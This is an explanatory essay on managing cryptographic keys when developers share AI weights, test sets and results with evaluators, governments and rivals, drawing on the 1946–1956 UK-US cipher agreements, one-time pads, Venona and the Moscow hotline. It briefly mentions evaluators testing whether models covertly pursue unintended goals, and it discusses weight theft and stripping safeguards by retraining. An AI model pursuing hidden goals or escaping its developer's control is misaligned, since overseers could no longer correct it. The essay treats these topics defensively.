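# Key management for exchanging sensitive AI model artefacts between parties with divergent interests

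## What do the parties exchange, and what could each of them lose?

Key management covers how people generate, distribute, store, replace and destroy cryptographic keys, which are short strings of random bits. Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the right key, so the file's secrecy depends on who holds that key. Banks and armed forces have dealt with this problem for decades. Developers of advanced AI models now face it too, because they sometimes have to let outsiders examine a model, or have to run it on someone else's machines, without fully trusting the other party. The other party often has secrets that it would rather not show the developer.

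How much the parties distrust each other varies a lot. A developer and an evaluator under contract want mostly the same thing, and worry about carelessness or a conflict of interest. A company and a government may disagree about whether a model should be sold at all, and two rival states would each expect the other to steal whatever it could. The mathematics is much the same in all these cases, but the parties need different arrangements for making, holding and releasing keys.

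### Model artefacts

A model artefact is any sensitive file produced by building or testing a model. The most valuable is usually the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever has the weights can usually run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't monitor it, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Inference code is the software that loads the weights and turns a prompt into an answer. A thief with the weights could probably write a substitute, but the original contains engineering that a competitor would like to copy.

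A test set is a collection of questions or tasks with a way of grading the answers. It loses most of its value if a developer trains a model on it, because a high score then shows little more than prior exposure to the questions. Publishing test sets about weapons or hacking can also be dangerous.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while producing an answer, and logs record prompts, answers and the model's use of tools. Both can reveal a good deal, even though they look like by-products. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator who sees log-probabilities (the scores a model gives each candidate for the next piece of text) may be able to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

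Evaluation results are smaller still, often a few pages and some transcripts. They are sensitive because they may contain working attacks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that results reveal a model's known vulnerabilities and its defences.

A compromise is the known or suspected exposure of a key or an artefact to someone not entitled to it. The owner of a compromised key can generate a new one in a moment, but nobody can recall a copied weight file. Replacing the key therefore protects only artefacts that the thief has not yet copied, because the old key still decrypts any stolen copy that was encrypted under it.

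### The parties and their interests

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold the weights. Outside evaluators include Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue unintended goals, and METR, which measures how much substantial work a model can do. Government institutes do similar testing with access to classified knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. A cloud host owns the computers a model runs on and may have no interest in the model itself, but its staff control the hardware. Rival developers or states become parties to an exchange when each side has promised to respect some limit and wants evidence that the other is complying.

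| Party | Wants to learn | Wants to hide | Wants to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the model can do, and what testers found | Weights, training methods, weak points in safeguards | That the tested model is the one it released |
| Outside evaluator | How the model behaves, including with safeguards off | Unpublished test questions and methods | That it fixed its tests in advance and reported honestly |
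| Government institute | Whether the model threatens national security | Classified tests and what they imply about its own knowledge | That it treated developers alike and protected their files |
| Cloud host | Enough to bill customers and stop abuse | Data-centre design and other customers' data | That it ran the agreed software and could not read the model |
| Rival developer or state | Whether the other side is keeping to a limit | Its own weights, methods and lead | Its own compliance, without giving the model away |

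One party often wants to learn what another wants to keep secret. A developer does not want to send its weights to an evaluator, and the evaluator does not want to send its test set to the developer. Either one of them must give its secret to the other, or both must send their secrets to a machine that neither can read, as in double-blind evaluation.

The possible losses are unequal. A developer can lose the product of an enormous investment through a single copy. An evaluator could lose months of work on a test set and, if the leak came from its own office, probably its access to future models. A government that exposes a classified hacking test gives other states information about which attacks it knows. Cloud hosts mainly risk losing customers.

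Developers can also lose a release date. OpenAI said on 26 June 2026 that it was restricting the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Earlier that month, the US Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them after 18 days, as Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to care who sees its test results, and how early, as well as who might steal its weights.

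### The cryptographic tools

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a file. It is fast enough for very large files, so any transfer of weights uses it to encrypt the weights themselves. The symmetric key that encrypts the artefact is called the data key. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, which is too many for any attacker to try them all.

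With some kinds of encryption, an attacker who cannot read a weight file can still flip bits in it, and the recipient would unknowingly decrypt a subtly damaged model. Authenticated encryption lets the recipient detect such tampering. The sender's software computes a short tag from the key and the data, and the recipient's software recomputes the tag and rejects the file if the two tags differ.

Two parties who have never met can use public-key cryptography to share a data key. Each has a pair of mathematically linked keys, one published and one kept private. A key encapsulation mechanism (KEM) uses the recipient's pair to give both parties a shared secret. The sender runs the mechanism on the recipient's public key, which produces a fresh secret and a short ciphertext. The sender transmits only the ciphertext, and the recipient uses the private key to recover the same secret from it. Both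 sides can then derive a wrapping key, which is used only to encrypt other keys, and the sender encrypts the data key with it before sending. This fails if the sender has an impostor's public key, so the parties need a trustworthy way to check whose key is whose.

A digital signature also uses a key pair. The signer uses the private key to compute the signature from a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. If an evaluator signs a set of results, later changes to them can be detected, and the evaluator will have a hard time denying having issued them.

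A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, or hash, commonly 256 bits long. Changing one weight in a model changes the hash completely, and for a sound function nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. A developer can give a tester the hash of the weights under test, and an auditor who later sees the released file can check that it matches. Hashing uses no key, so it hides short messages poorly. Anyone can hash the words "pass" and "fail" and see which result matches.

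A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs operations with them internally, returning only the results. An intruder who takes over the server attached to an HSM may be able to make the HSM decrypt data while the intrusion lasts, but cannot extract the key.

### Two terabytes and 32 bytes

The difference in size between a model and its key best shows why key management is worth the trouble. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 2 terabytes. The 256-bit key that protects it takes up 32 bytes, so the file is about 62 billion times larger.

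Copying the weights at one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, and a security team has a fair chance of noticing a transfer of that size. The 32-byte key fits on a slip of paper as 64 hexadecimal characters. Encryption lets the parties send the weights over ordinary networks, store them on disks they do not especially trust, and concentrate their guards, locked rooms and paperwork on the key. However, a thief who already has a copy of the encrypted file needs only the key to read it, and monitoring for large transfers will not detect the theft of the key.

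Once a recipient who properly holds the key has decrypted the weights, encryption no longer protects them, and the recipient can copy, alter or pass them on like any other file. Meta's LLaMA model is the standard example. In February 2023 Meta distributed it to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Better encryption in transit would not have prevented the leak, because the researchers were meant to be able to open the files.

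A contract can require the recipient to delete everything afterwards, but the recipient has no general way to prove that it kept no copy. Never giving the recipient the plaintext is a stronger protection. A developer can answer queries from its own servers, or release the key only to a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated environment whose memory is encrypted so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Both options are slower or less convenient, and the parties must instead trust whoever runs the server or built the chip.

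### How outsiders get access now

Most outside evaluators have no access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators often have only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read answers, with little technical information and only days to work. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make access easier to discuss. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. AL2 adds more documentation and partial views of the internals, such as log-probabilities. AL3 covers full access to weights, activations and training details.

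Black-box access suits a developer's security team well, but it suits the evaluator less, who has to send every test question to a server where the developer can see it and may log it. Even the shallowest kind of access therefore requires the evaluator to give the developer a sensitive artefact, its test questions.

Hurel and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt so far to connect types of access with types of risk. They held three workshops with a total of 39 experts between October and December 2025, and rated how much each type of access would contribute to each type of harm. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism, without which the attack would be significantly harder. "Medium" means that it meaningfully helps, and "low" means that its contribution is indirect or limited. The columns below are those most relevant to the custody of files and keys. The full matrix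 also covers reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation, jailbreaks and weaponisation.

| Type of access | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlives its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
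| Configuration | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and environment | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues call these expert judgements indicative, and Google supported the project. The entry for lingering read access is blank, perhaps because a thief needs to copy the weights only once. Credential theft is rated at least medium in seven of the eight rows, which is a decent argument for treating passwords, tokens and keys as a central problem whatever the depth of access. The recommended controls support this, since they include hardware security keys for logging in and credentials that expire automatically, alongside enclaves for access to weights and environments that block export.

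The matrix has no category for the evaluator's risk that a developer will train on its secret test set, because the exercise was about the dangers of giving outsiders access. It also leaves out government regulators as evaluators, although the largest changes in 2026 involved governments.

### Government testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US body that tests commercial models. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements for CAISI to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026). Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements support testing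 in classified environments.

Both details make key management more important. Losing a version without safeguards would be worse than losing the one on sale. And since classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, testing on them probably requires copying the weights off the developer's own machines.

A second channel opened on 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to such a model for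 up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. That access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The White House finished the framework in August and has kept it private. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The text was still unreleased on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed, among other unknowns, whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company in the programme might be unable to send the British institute the same files it gives the US government. Outsiders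 also cannot tell whether participants hand over weights or provide a connection to a model on their own servers. If they hand over weights, it is also unclear who holds the keys.

The programme excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. A senior official said in August that the NSA wants access to "all" models, but the agency's deputy director did not name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

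The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that, under the programme, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have cleared staff and secure facilities, assess the standards independently. That would improve the testing, but it would also add another organisation to those handling the artefacts.

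The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a more practical worry, that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems makes those systems a target. This seems right even if every official involved behaves perfectly. A single agency store holding several developers' files would be worth more to a spy than any one company's servers, unless each developer's files were encrypted under separate keys.

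On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord that commits them to audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If those auditors need to see more than documents, each developer will have to issue and track another set of keys.

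### A scale for the threat

Whether an arrangement is secure enough depends on who is trying to break it. The usual scale for judging this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The report lists 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and a developer at each level can probably defeat attackers of the matching class.

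| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
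| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budgets are from 2024. AI models now do part of the work of finding and exploiting software flaws, so an attack of a given quality very likely costs less, and a developer that met SL3 under those budgets may have less protection than SL3 was meant to provide. The ordering of the classes remains more reliable than the budgets, and later work has begun to turn SL5 into a detailed standard.

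RAND designed the scale for a developer guarding its own weights. In an exchange, at least two organisations hold something worth stealing, and their security levels rarely match. If a developer at SL3 sends a weight file and its key to an evaluator at SL1 or SL2, whose dozen staff work from ordinary laptops, an attacker who wants the weights will target the evaluator.

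## How did Britain and the United States agree on ciphers for shared intelligence?

Britain and the United States agreed in March 1946 to continue exchanging communications intelligence, information obtained by intercepting other governments' messages and, where possible, breaking their codes. If either country accidentally revealed that it was reading a foreign cipher, the foreign government could change the cipher and both countries would lose the source. So they needed rules about which ciphers could carry the shared material, who approved those ciphers and who could see the intelligence. The NSA declassified many of these rules in 2010.

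### The rules of 1946

Two boards ran the exchange, STANCIB in Washington and the London Signal Intelligence Board (LSIB). Paragraph 21 of *Appendix A to British-U.S. C.I. Agreement* (1946) required senders of encrypted intelligence to use cryptographic channels reserved exclusively for it and at least as secure as the Combined Cipher Machine (CCM), which the two countries had developed together during the war. Emergencies and raw intercepts had their own rules. Exclusive channels presumably limited the damage from a theft, since a spy who stole an army's keys would not get the intelligence traffic as well.

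Paragraph 21 left approval to one board or the other "as appropriate", which probably means that each board approved the channels on its own side. For links between the two countries, paragraph 4 of *Appendix F to British-U.S. C.I. Agreement* (1946) required both boards to approve the cryptographic aids, so either country could veto a cipher. The paragraph did not require them to explain a refusal, so a country that knew how to break a cipher could reject it without revealing the method.

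Agencies had to send unencrypted top secret papers sealed, by officer courier or another trusted carrier, over routes that a board had approved. They could also send them over fully protected internal lines, or over an outside landline if a board had approved that use. Less secret unencrypted material could also go by protected post, such as US registered mail.

Appendix F also barred each country from sending unencrypted intelligence by air or land across territory outside American and British control, unless both agreed. Both also had to agree before either could carry raw intercepts over the country whose messages had been intercepted. An aircraft that came down there would have shown that country's government which of its messages the allies were collecting.

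Each board had to keep a list of everyone it had cleared and briefed to read the decrypted messages, and tell the other roughly how many there were. The boards denied access to anyone likely to use the intelligence for commercial gain. Everyone with access had to keep the information secret indefinitely, even if somebody else published it.

### A shared machine with a short cycle

The Combined Cipher Machine (CCM) was a compromise between Britain's Typex and the United States' ECM, also called SIGABA. In June 1942 the allies agreed that the US Navy would design adaptors to make both machines work as a common third one, according to the historian Ralph Erskine's account on Crypto Cellar, a website of cipher-machine records. All five British and American services were using the CCM by April 1944. The two countries could then exchange messages while each kept its own machine for its own traffic.

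All these were rotor machines. For each letter, an electric current passes through a row of wired wheels, or rotors, which scramble the alphabet. The rotors turn as the operator types, so the same letter comes out differently from one moment to the next. After a certain number of letters, called the machine's period, the rotors return to their starting positions and the sequence of substitutions repeats. A message longer than the period gives a codebreaker two or more stretches of text enciphered in the same way, and comparing them can reveal the original text.

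The CCM's designers intended a period of at least 4,394 letters. In the spring of 1943, a US Navy laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that some rotors cut it to 338. The usual limit on a message was 200 groups, or 1,000 letters at the standard five letters per group, so a full-length message could run through the 338-letter cycle almost three times.

The Navy limited message lengths on the laboratory's own link in June 1943, but apparently not on other circuits until early 1944. Hugh Alexander, who led the British work on German naval Enigma, heard about the problem only when he visited Washington that February. He immediately told London to limit its CCM messages to 70 groups (350 letters), little more than one short cycle. Banning certain combinations of rotors mostly solved the problem, although British analysts were still finding faulty rotor sets in March 1945, including one planned for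 use that August. German codebreakers had collected CCM traffic but made no progress in breaking it, and Erskine thinks the Allies were lucky.

The CCM's faults were already documented when the boards made it their minimum standard in 1946. By July 1949 the British chiefs of staff were reporting that experts in both countries thought its principles too weak for another emergency. A new channel only as secure as the CCM would still have met the wording of paragraph 21. A minimum standard that names a product is easy to understand, but it becomes weaker as attacks on the product improve.

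### Why the best machines stayed national

The obvious replacement was the ECM, but the United States did not want to share it. *Replacement of the Present Combined Cipher Machine*, an American draft from September 1949, argues that a government should not fully share its methods of protecting its own communications, because an enemy might overrun an ally, or the ally might become an enemy. The greater concern was losing American intelligence, rather than the security of American messages. Any government that learned a strong design could adopt it, and US codebreakers would then be unable to read its traffic.

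Britain had asked for a full exchange of cryptographic principles or, failing that, the details of the ECM. Typex needed replacing soon, and the Royal Navy's smaller ships had room for only one machine, which would have to handle both national and combined messages. The American drafters recommended refusing the full exchange but releasing the ECM, because British experts had already described its principles quite accurately and the United States had an improved version it could keep to itself.

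Physical security had also been an obstacle. In 1947 there were signs that Britain protected its cipher equipment less strictly than the American services did, so the two sides agreed to settle common handling rules before discussing a replacement any further. They did so in October 1948. The 1949 draft still required identical security regulations before any disclosure of the ECM. A developer dealing with a less well-protected evaluator could sensibly do the same and agree on handling rules before sharing secrets.

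In December 1949 the US chiefs of staff went against the draft's advice and offered Britain a different design, a seven-rotor machine later called BRUTUS. Before the conference on BRUTUS, American delegates learned that the ECM was "out of the picture", according to the minutes of the BRUSA COMSEC Conference's *Second Meeting of the U.S. Plenary Committee* (1950). They had a list of the models and drawings they could show. Every paper for the British had to go through the director's office at the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), NSA's predecessor, which would keep a record of it.

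In its *Report to the British Chiefs of Staff* (1950), the UK/US Communications Security Conference recommended the BRUTUS cipher machine, with full use by 1 January 1955. Each country would independently study the machine's security, including the rotor wiring, the preparation of key lists and how operators told each other their settings, and then exchange papers with the other. Neither would disclose the design outside the United States and the Commonwealth unless both agreed, and the two would meet annually for the next four years.

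While they waited, AFSA discovered on 4 December 1951 that an attacker who knew the CCM's rotors could break its messages very quickly. AFSA's *Possible Cryptanalytic Compromise of the Combined Cipher Machine* (1951) records that the agency informed the American services and London, and asked them to cut use of the machine to an absolute minimum. London accepted a new operating procedure, which took effect on 7 January 1952, 34 days after the discovery. In 1943 and 1944, by contrast, news of a serious fault had taken more than six months to reach some of the people relying on the machine.

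At the end of 1952 Britain still wanted the agreed replacement, BRUTUS, but the US chiefs had come to favour a newer design called ADONIS. ADONIS used rotors with 36 contacts instead of 26 and matched other US equipment in development. NSA's *Replacement of the Combined Cipher Machine*, a draft reply to the British, proposed delaying the decision for at least 120 days while the American services tested ADONIS. The draft also shows that the United States had by then authorised disclosure of the ECM to Britain as a stopgap, about three years after Britain had asked for it.

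Britain and the United States agreed in 1949 that the CCM was inadequate, but they argued for more than three years over its successor and kept using the CCM with modifications in the meantime. NATO eventually replaced it with machines of both designs, according to Crypto Cellar's *The Combined Cipher Machine (CCM)*. The ADONIS machine became the KL-7, and a version of the BRUTUS machine became the KL-47.

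### Two verdicts on each device

In November 1953 British and American specialists assessed several dozen cipher devices and procedures that were in use or under development. The UK/US Communications Security Conference's *Report of the Security Sub-Committee to the Executive Committee* (1953) lists the two countries' opinions separately where they differed. The table gives a selection. Most of the favourable verdicts assumed that operators would do their jobs properly.

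| Equipment or method | British verdict | American verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CCM, newest version | Adequate for at most three years; replace as soon as possible | Same |
| BRUTUS | Secure for at least five years | Same |
| ADONIS | Secure for at least ten years, but recent changes need study | Secure for twenty years |
| POLLUX, a simpler procedure for the ADONIS machine | Opposed to sending the machine settings undisguised; needs study | Adequate for low-level messages; keep traffic under review |
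| SIGTOT, a one-time tape machine | Secure if the tapes pass checks and operators cannot reuse them | Same |
| AFSAY D.807, a speech scrambler | Not secure for Secret traffic if an enemy can intercept and record it | Secure for all traffic, subject to study of interception |
| American method of producing one-time pads | Needs study | Secure |

The CCM version with at most three years left had entered service only six months earlier. British specialists also expected ADONIS to last at least twice as long as BRUTUS, although their chiefs of staff had been pressing for BRUTUS a year before. The choice of cipher evidently depended as much on ships, factories and delivery dates as on cryptographic strength.

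SIGTOT combined each message with a paper tape of random key. Both countries accepted it for every classification of traffic, but only if the tapes met an adequate standard and a physical mechanism prevented reuse. They applied the tape standard to several other one-time systems too. The sub-committee recommended that one-time tape equipment use only tape produced and checked to agreed UK/US standards. For one-time pads, the British would not yet vouch for an American production method that the Americans considered secure. Even a good cipher fails if its keys are predictable, so each country had reason to examine how the other made its keys.

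The two sides had agreed how to express an assessment, which makes their disagreements easier to interpret. Users had to state the expected traffic, the message lengths, the number of people holding the key, the risk of capture and whether the operators were career or casual staff. They also had to set a "confidence factor", roughly the share of messages they could tolerate an enemy reading within a given time. The same machine could therefore be acceptable for weather reports but not for war plans. The sub-committee also proposed exchanging working codebreakers between NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, which would let each side see how the other reached its assessments.

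### The revision of 1955 and 1956

The boards began a general revision of their agreement in May 1955. The released papers in LSIB's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) include a text that NSA and GCHQ representatives had informally agreed by October 1956. This text is an unsigned working draft, so the final terms may differ.

Under the draft, the boards would decide policy, such as secrecy rules and relations with other countries, and leave technical arrangements to the directors of NSA and GCHQ. Appendix H required combined intelligence communications to use common cryptographic aids, which the two sides would continuously review to maintain and increase security. The released wording of that appendix doesn't specify a standard machine, so the obligation would still apply if the machines were replaced.

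Either party could withhold the products of intelligence work, such as decrypted messages, only with the other's agreement. Under paragraph 5(b), it could withhold information about methods and techniques just by giving notice, so the other side would at least know that something was missing. The notice had to describe the information well enough to convey its significance, but the withholding party judged whether the description was sufficient.

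Each party also needed the other's consent before dealing with third parties on communications intelligence or telling them that the agreement existed. The two boards had to approve third-party recipients jointly. Separate, looser rules applied to Commonwealth countries.

A smaller change concerned the codewords that marked the most sensitive documents. The rules attached to the *Final Report* (1953) of a March 1953 conference on intelligence security called for new codewords every two years, or sooner if both boards agreed. The 1956 draft would require a change whenever either board thought one necessary. A codeword is only a label, but the same division of powers makes sense for keys. Release to an outsider should need both parties' consent because it cannot be undone. Either party should be able to demand a replacement key, since an unnecessary replacement only creates some extra work.

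Under paragraph 12, either side could end the whole agreement at any time by giving notice. The paragraph makes no provision for material already exchanged.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The allies wanted each other to read the messages. Their ciphers protected the link against the Soviet Union and other outsiders. After decryption, the allies relied on vetted staff, common rules and the knowledge that a careless partner might stop receiving intelligence. A developer that sends model weights to an evaluator is often worried about the evaluator itself. A jointly approved cipher does not reduce that risk, and a short contract gives the developer much less leverage than decades of mutual dependence gave the allies. Rival states may have almost no such leverage over each other, and the Moscow–Washington hotline is a closer precedent for them.

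Termination is also harder to handle with AI. An ally that left the intelligence exchange would keep some old reports, which mostly lost value as events moved on, but an evaluator or government that left an AI agreement with a copy of the weights would keep a working model. An AI agreement therefore needs exit terms that paragraph 12 lacks.

The main reason for building a separate shared machine has largely disappeared. In 1949 a strong cipher design was a secret, and giving it to an ally meant losing control of it. Developers and governments can now use the same published algorithms for shared files and for their own, and only the keys need to be different. They can cooperate without settling for a weaker cipher, but they still have to agree on which one to use and who checks the equipment.

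Joint approval, independent assessment and a common minimum for handling carry over fairly well to AI agreements, because none of them requires much trust. The notice rule also looks useful. For example, a developer could tell an evaluator that it was withholding the model's activations and explain which conclusions the gap would affect. The third-party rule covers sharing with foreign governments, which is still an open question about the White House testing framework. The 1956 negotiators wrote down who had to consent, and anyone drafting an AI agreement could do the same and publish that part without exposing technical details.

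The allied papers contain much less about the daily handling of keys. An annex to Appendix H covers working arrangements for communications in at least a dozen sheets, but the released copy is almost entirely blank. The 1946 text provides only that the two sides will supply cryptographic aids "as mutually agreed". The released pages do not show who generated the keys for the intelligence links, how couriers delivered them or how often the keys changed.

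## When is one-time key material worth using?

Britain and the United States argued over rotor machines for years because each machine's security depended on a design that somebody might learn to break. A one-time pad avoids that problem. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length, the recipient reverses the process with an identical copy of the key, and both then destroy their copies. If the key is truly random, secret and never reused, no improvement in mathematics or computers will help an eavesdropper read the message. But the parties have to make, deliver and guard one byte of key for every byte they will send.

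### How the pad works

Computers usually combine the message and the key using exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The sender computes the ciphertext C = M ⊕ K from the message M and the key K. Applying the same key again restores the message, so the recipient computes M = C ⊕ K.

Suppose an evaluator and a developer share a random eight-bit key, and the evaluator sends the developer a single letter, P for pass or F for fail. In ASCII, P is 01010000.

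| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Message (P) | 01010000 |
| Key | 10110110 |
| Ciphertext | 11100110 |

Trying all 256 possible keys gives an eavesdropper every possible eight-bit message exactly once. The key 10100000, for instance, turns the same ciphertext into 01000110, which is F. Since every key was equally likely, the eavesdropper knows no more about the result than before intercepting the ciphertext. The length of a message remains visible, so parties who want to hide it have to pad short messages to a standard size.

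A cipher has perfect secrecy if someone who has seen the ciphertext should assign each message the same probability as before. In symbols, P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m) for every possible message m and ciphertext c. Claude Shannon used the term in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) and proved that a cipher can achieve perfect secrecy only if it has at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

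Perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. For any given ciphertext, every possible message must have some key that encrypts it to that ciphertext, since otherwise an eavesdropper could rule the message out. Two messages can't share a key for the same ciphertext, because the recipient would not know which one to read. There are 2ⁿ possible messages of n bits, so there must be at least 2ⁿ keys, and it takes at least n bits to specify one of them. No cipher can therefore give a 2-terabyte file perfect secrecy with a 32-byte key.

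### Reused keys and Venona

If a sender uses the same key for two messages, anyone who intercepts both can remove the key by combining them:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (M₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ K) = M₁ ⊕ M₂

Encrypting F with the key in the table gives 11110000. XORing that with the earlier ciphertext gives 00010110, which is also the result of XORing P with F. An eavesdropper who guesses one letter can therefore compute the other. With longer messages, codebreakers guess a common phrase in one and check whether readable text appears at the same place in the other. AI logs and evaluation reports would make this easy because they are full of standard headings and repeated field names.

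Soviet diplomats and spies reused keys in the 1940s without knowing it. Their clerks replaced words with numbers from a codebook, then added digits from a one-time pad, much like XOR but in decimal. In early 1942, with the German army still near Moscow, the organisation that printed the pads duplicated some 35,000 pages and bound the copies into different pads. Two clerks on different continents could then encrypt with the same page, each believing it was unique.

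In February 1943, the US Army began studying the Soviet traffic later codenamed Venona. That October, Richard Hallock found signs that key material had been reused in trade messages. The codebreakers still had to reconstruct the underlying codebooks, and Meredith Gardner did not read parts of the intelligence traffic until 1946. By the time the project closed in 1980, they had read all or part of about 3,000 messages, which helped identify the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs.

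Many of the decrypts have large gaps. In one diplomatic message in the Wilson Center's *Venona USA Diplomatic*, in a version dated 27 May 1968, 20 code groups in a row are marked as unrecovered and another 67 as unrecoverable, presumably because no second message had used that stretch of key. The clerks had followed the rules, and the printers were at fault. Parties exchanging AI files would need to inspect how a pad is made as well as how it is used, as the British and American specialists recommended for one-time tapes in 1953.

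### Detecting changes

A one-time pad hides a message but does not reveal whether anyone has changed it. An attacker who knows that the evaluator sent the letter P can XOR its ciphertext with 00010110, the XOR of the ASCII codes for P and F, and the developer will see an F after decryption. The attacker does not need the key, only a good idea of the message's content and layout.

A one-time authentication code solves this with a tag, as authenticated encryption does, and needs only a little more random key. In the simplest version, both parties share two secret random numbers, a and b, each smaller than a large prime p. The sender treats the message as a number m and computes the tag t = am + b (mod p), which is the remainder when am + b is divided by p.

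An attacker who sees one message m and its tag t = am + b (mod p) has one equation with two unknowns, a and b. For every possible a there is exactly one b that fits, so a could still be anything. To replace m with m′, the attacker must supply a tag t′ for which a(m′ − m) = t′ − t (mod p). Only one value of a makes any given forgery work, so the chance of success is 1 in p, even with unlimited computing power. If the parties use the same a and b for two different messages, the attacker has two equations and can solve for both numbers.

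For longer messages, the sender splits the file into L blocks, records its length in the first block, and computes t = b + m₁a + m₂a² + … + m_L·a^L (mod p). A forgery now works for at most L values of a, because a polynomial of degree L has at most L roots, so the forger's chance is at most L in p. With 16-byte blocks and a 130-bit prime, a 1-megabyte report has about 62,500 blocks and the chance is below 1 in 10³⁴. The two secret numbers take up about 33 bytes however long the file is, so they could protect even a 2-terabyte weight file against tampering, although hiding that file would take 2 terabytes of key.

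### The Washington–Moscow hotline

Rival governments have shared one-time keys for decades. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took about 12 hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret a 3,000-word message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. On 20 June 1963, the two governments agreed on a faster link. It ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier, and carried teleprinter text rather than speech.

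Choosing a cipher machine could have been the hardest part. In 1949 American officials had hesitated to show their best machine even to Britain. One-time tape avoided this problem, because a machine that merely combines two tapes reveals nothing about how its owner protects other messages. The principle had also been public for decades, since the American engineer Gilbert Vernam devised it for teleprinters in 1917. For two governments that already had good ciphers, keeping those ciphers hidden probably mattered more than perfect secrecy.

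The United States and the Soviet Union encrypted their hotline with the ETCRRM, a one-time tape machine that the Norwegian firm STK had developed around 1953 for Norway's armed forces and NATO, according to Crypto Museum's *ETCRRM*. The two sides treated STK as neutral, although Norway belonged to NATO and the firm was a subsidiary of the American company ITT. The United States supplied Moscow with four machines, at Soviet expense, along with blank tape and a year's spare parts.

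The machine combined each five-bit character of a message with the next character on a punched paper key tape, and a machine with an identical tape reversed this at the other end. Khrushchev's 3,000 words would have used roughly 18,000 characters of key, or about 45 metres of tape at the usual ten characters to the inch. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024), each roll had a stamp on its side that would be distorted if an intruder unrolled the tape, because the intruder could not rewind it at exactly the same tension. A recipient who checked the stamp could discard a tampered roll before anyone used it, although the stamp could not prevent someone from copying the key.

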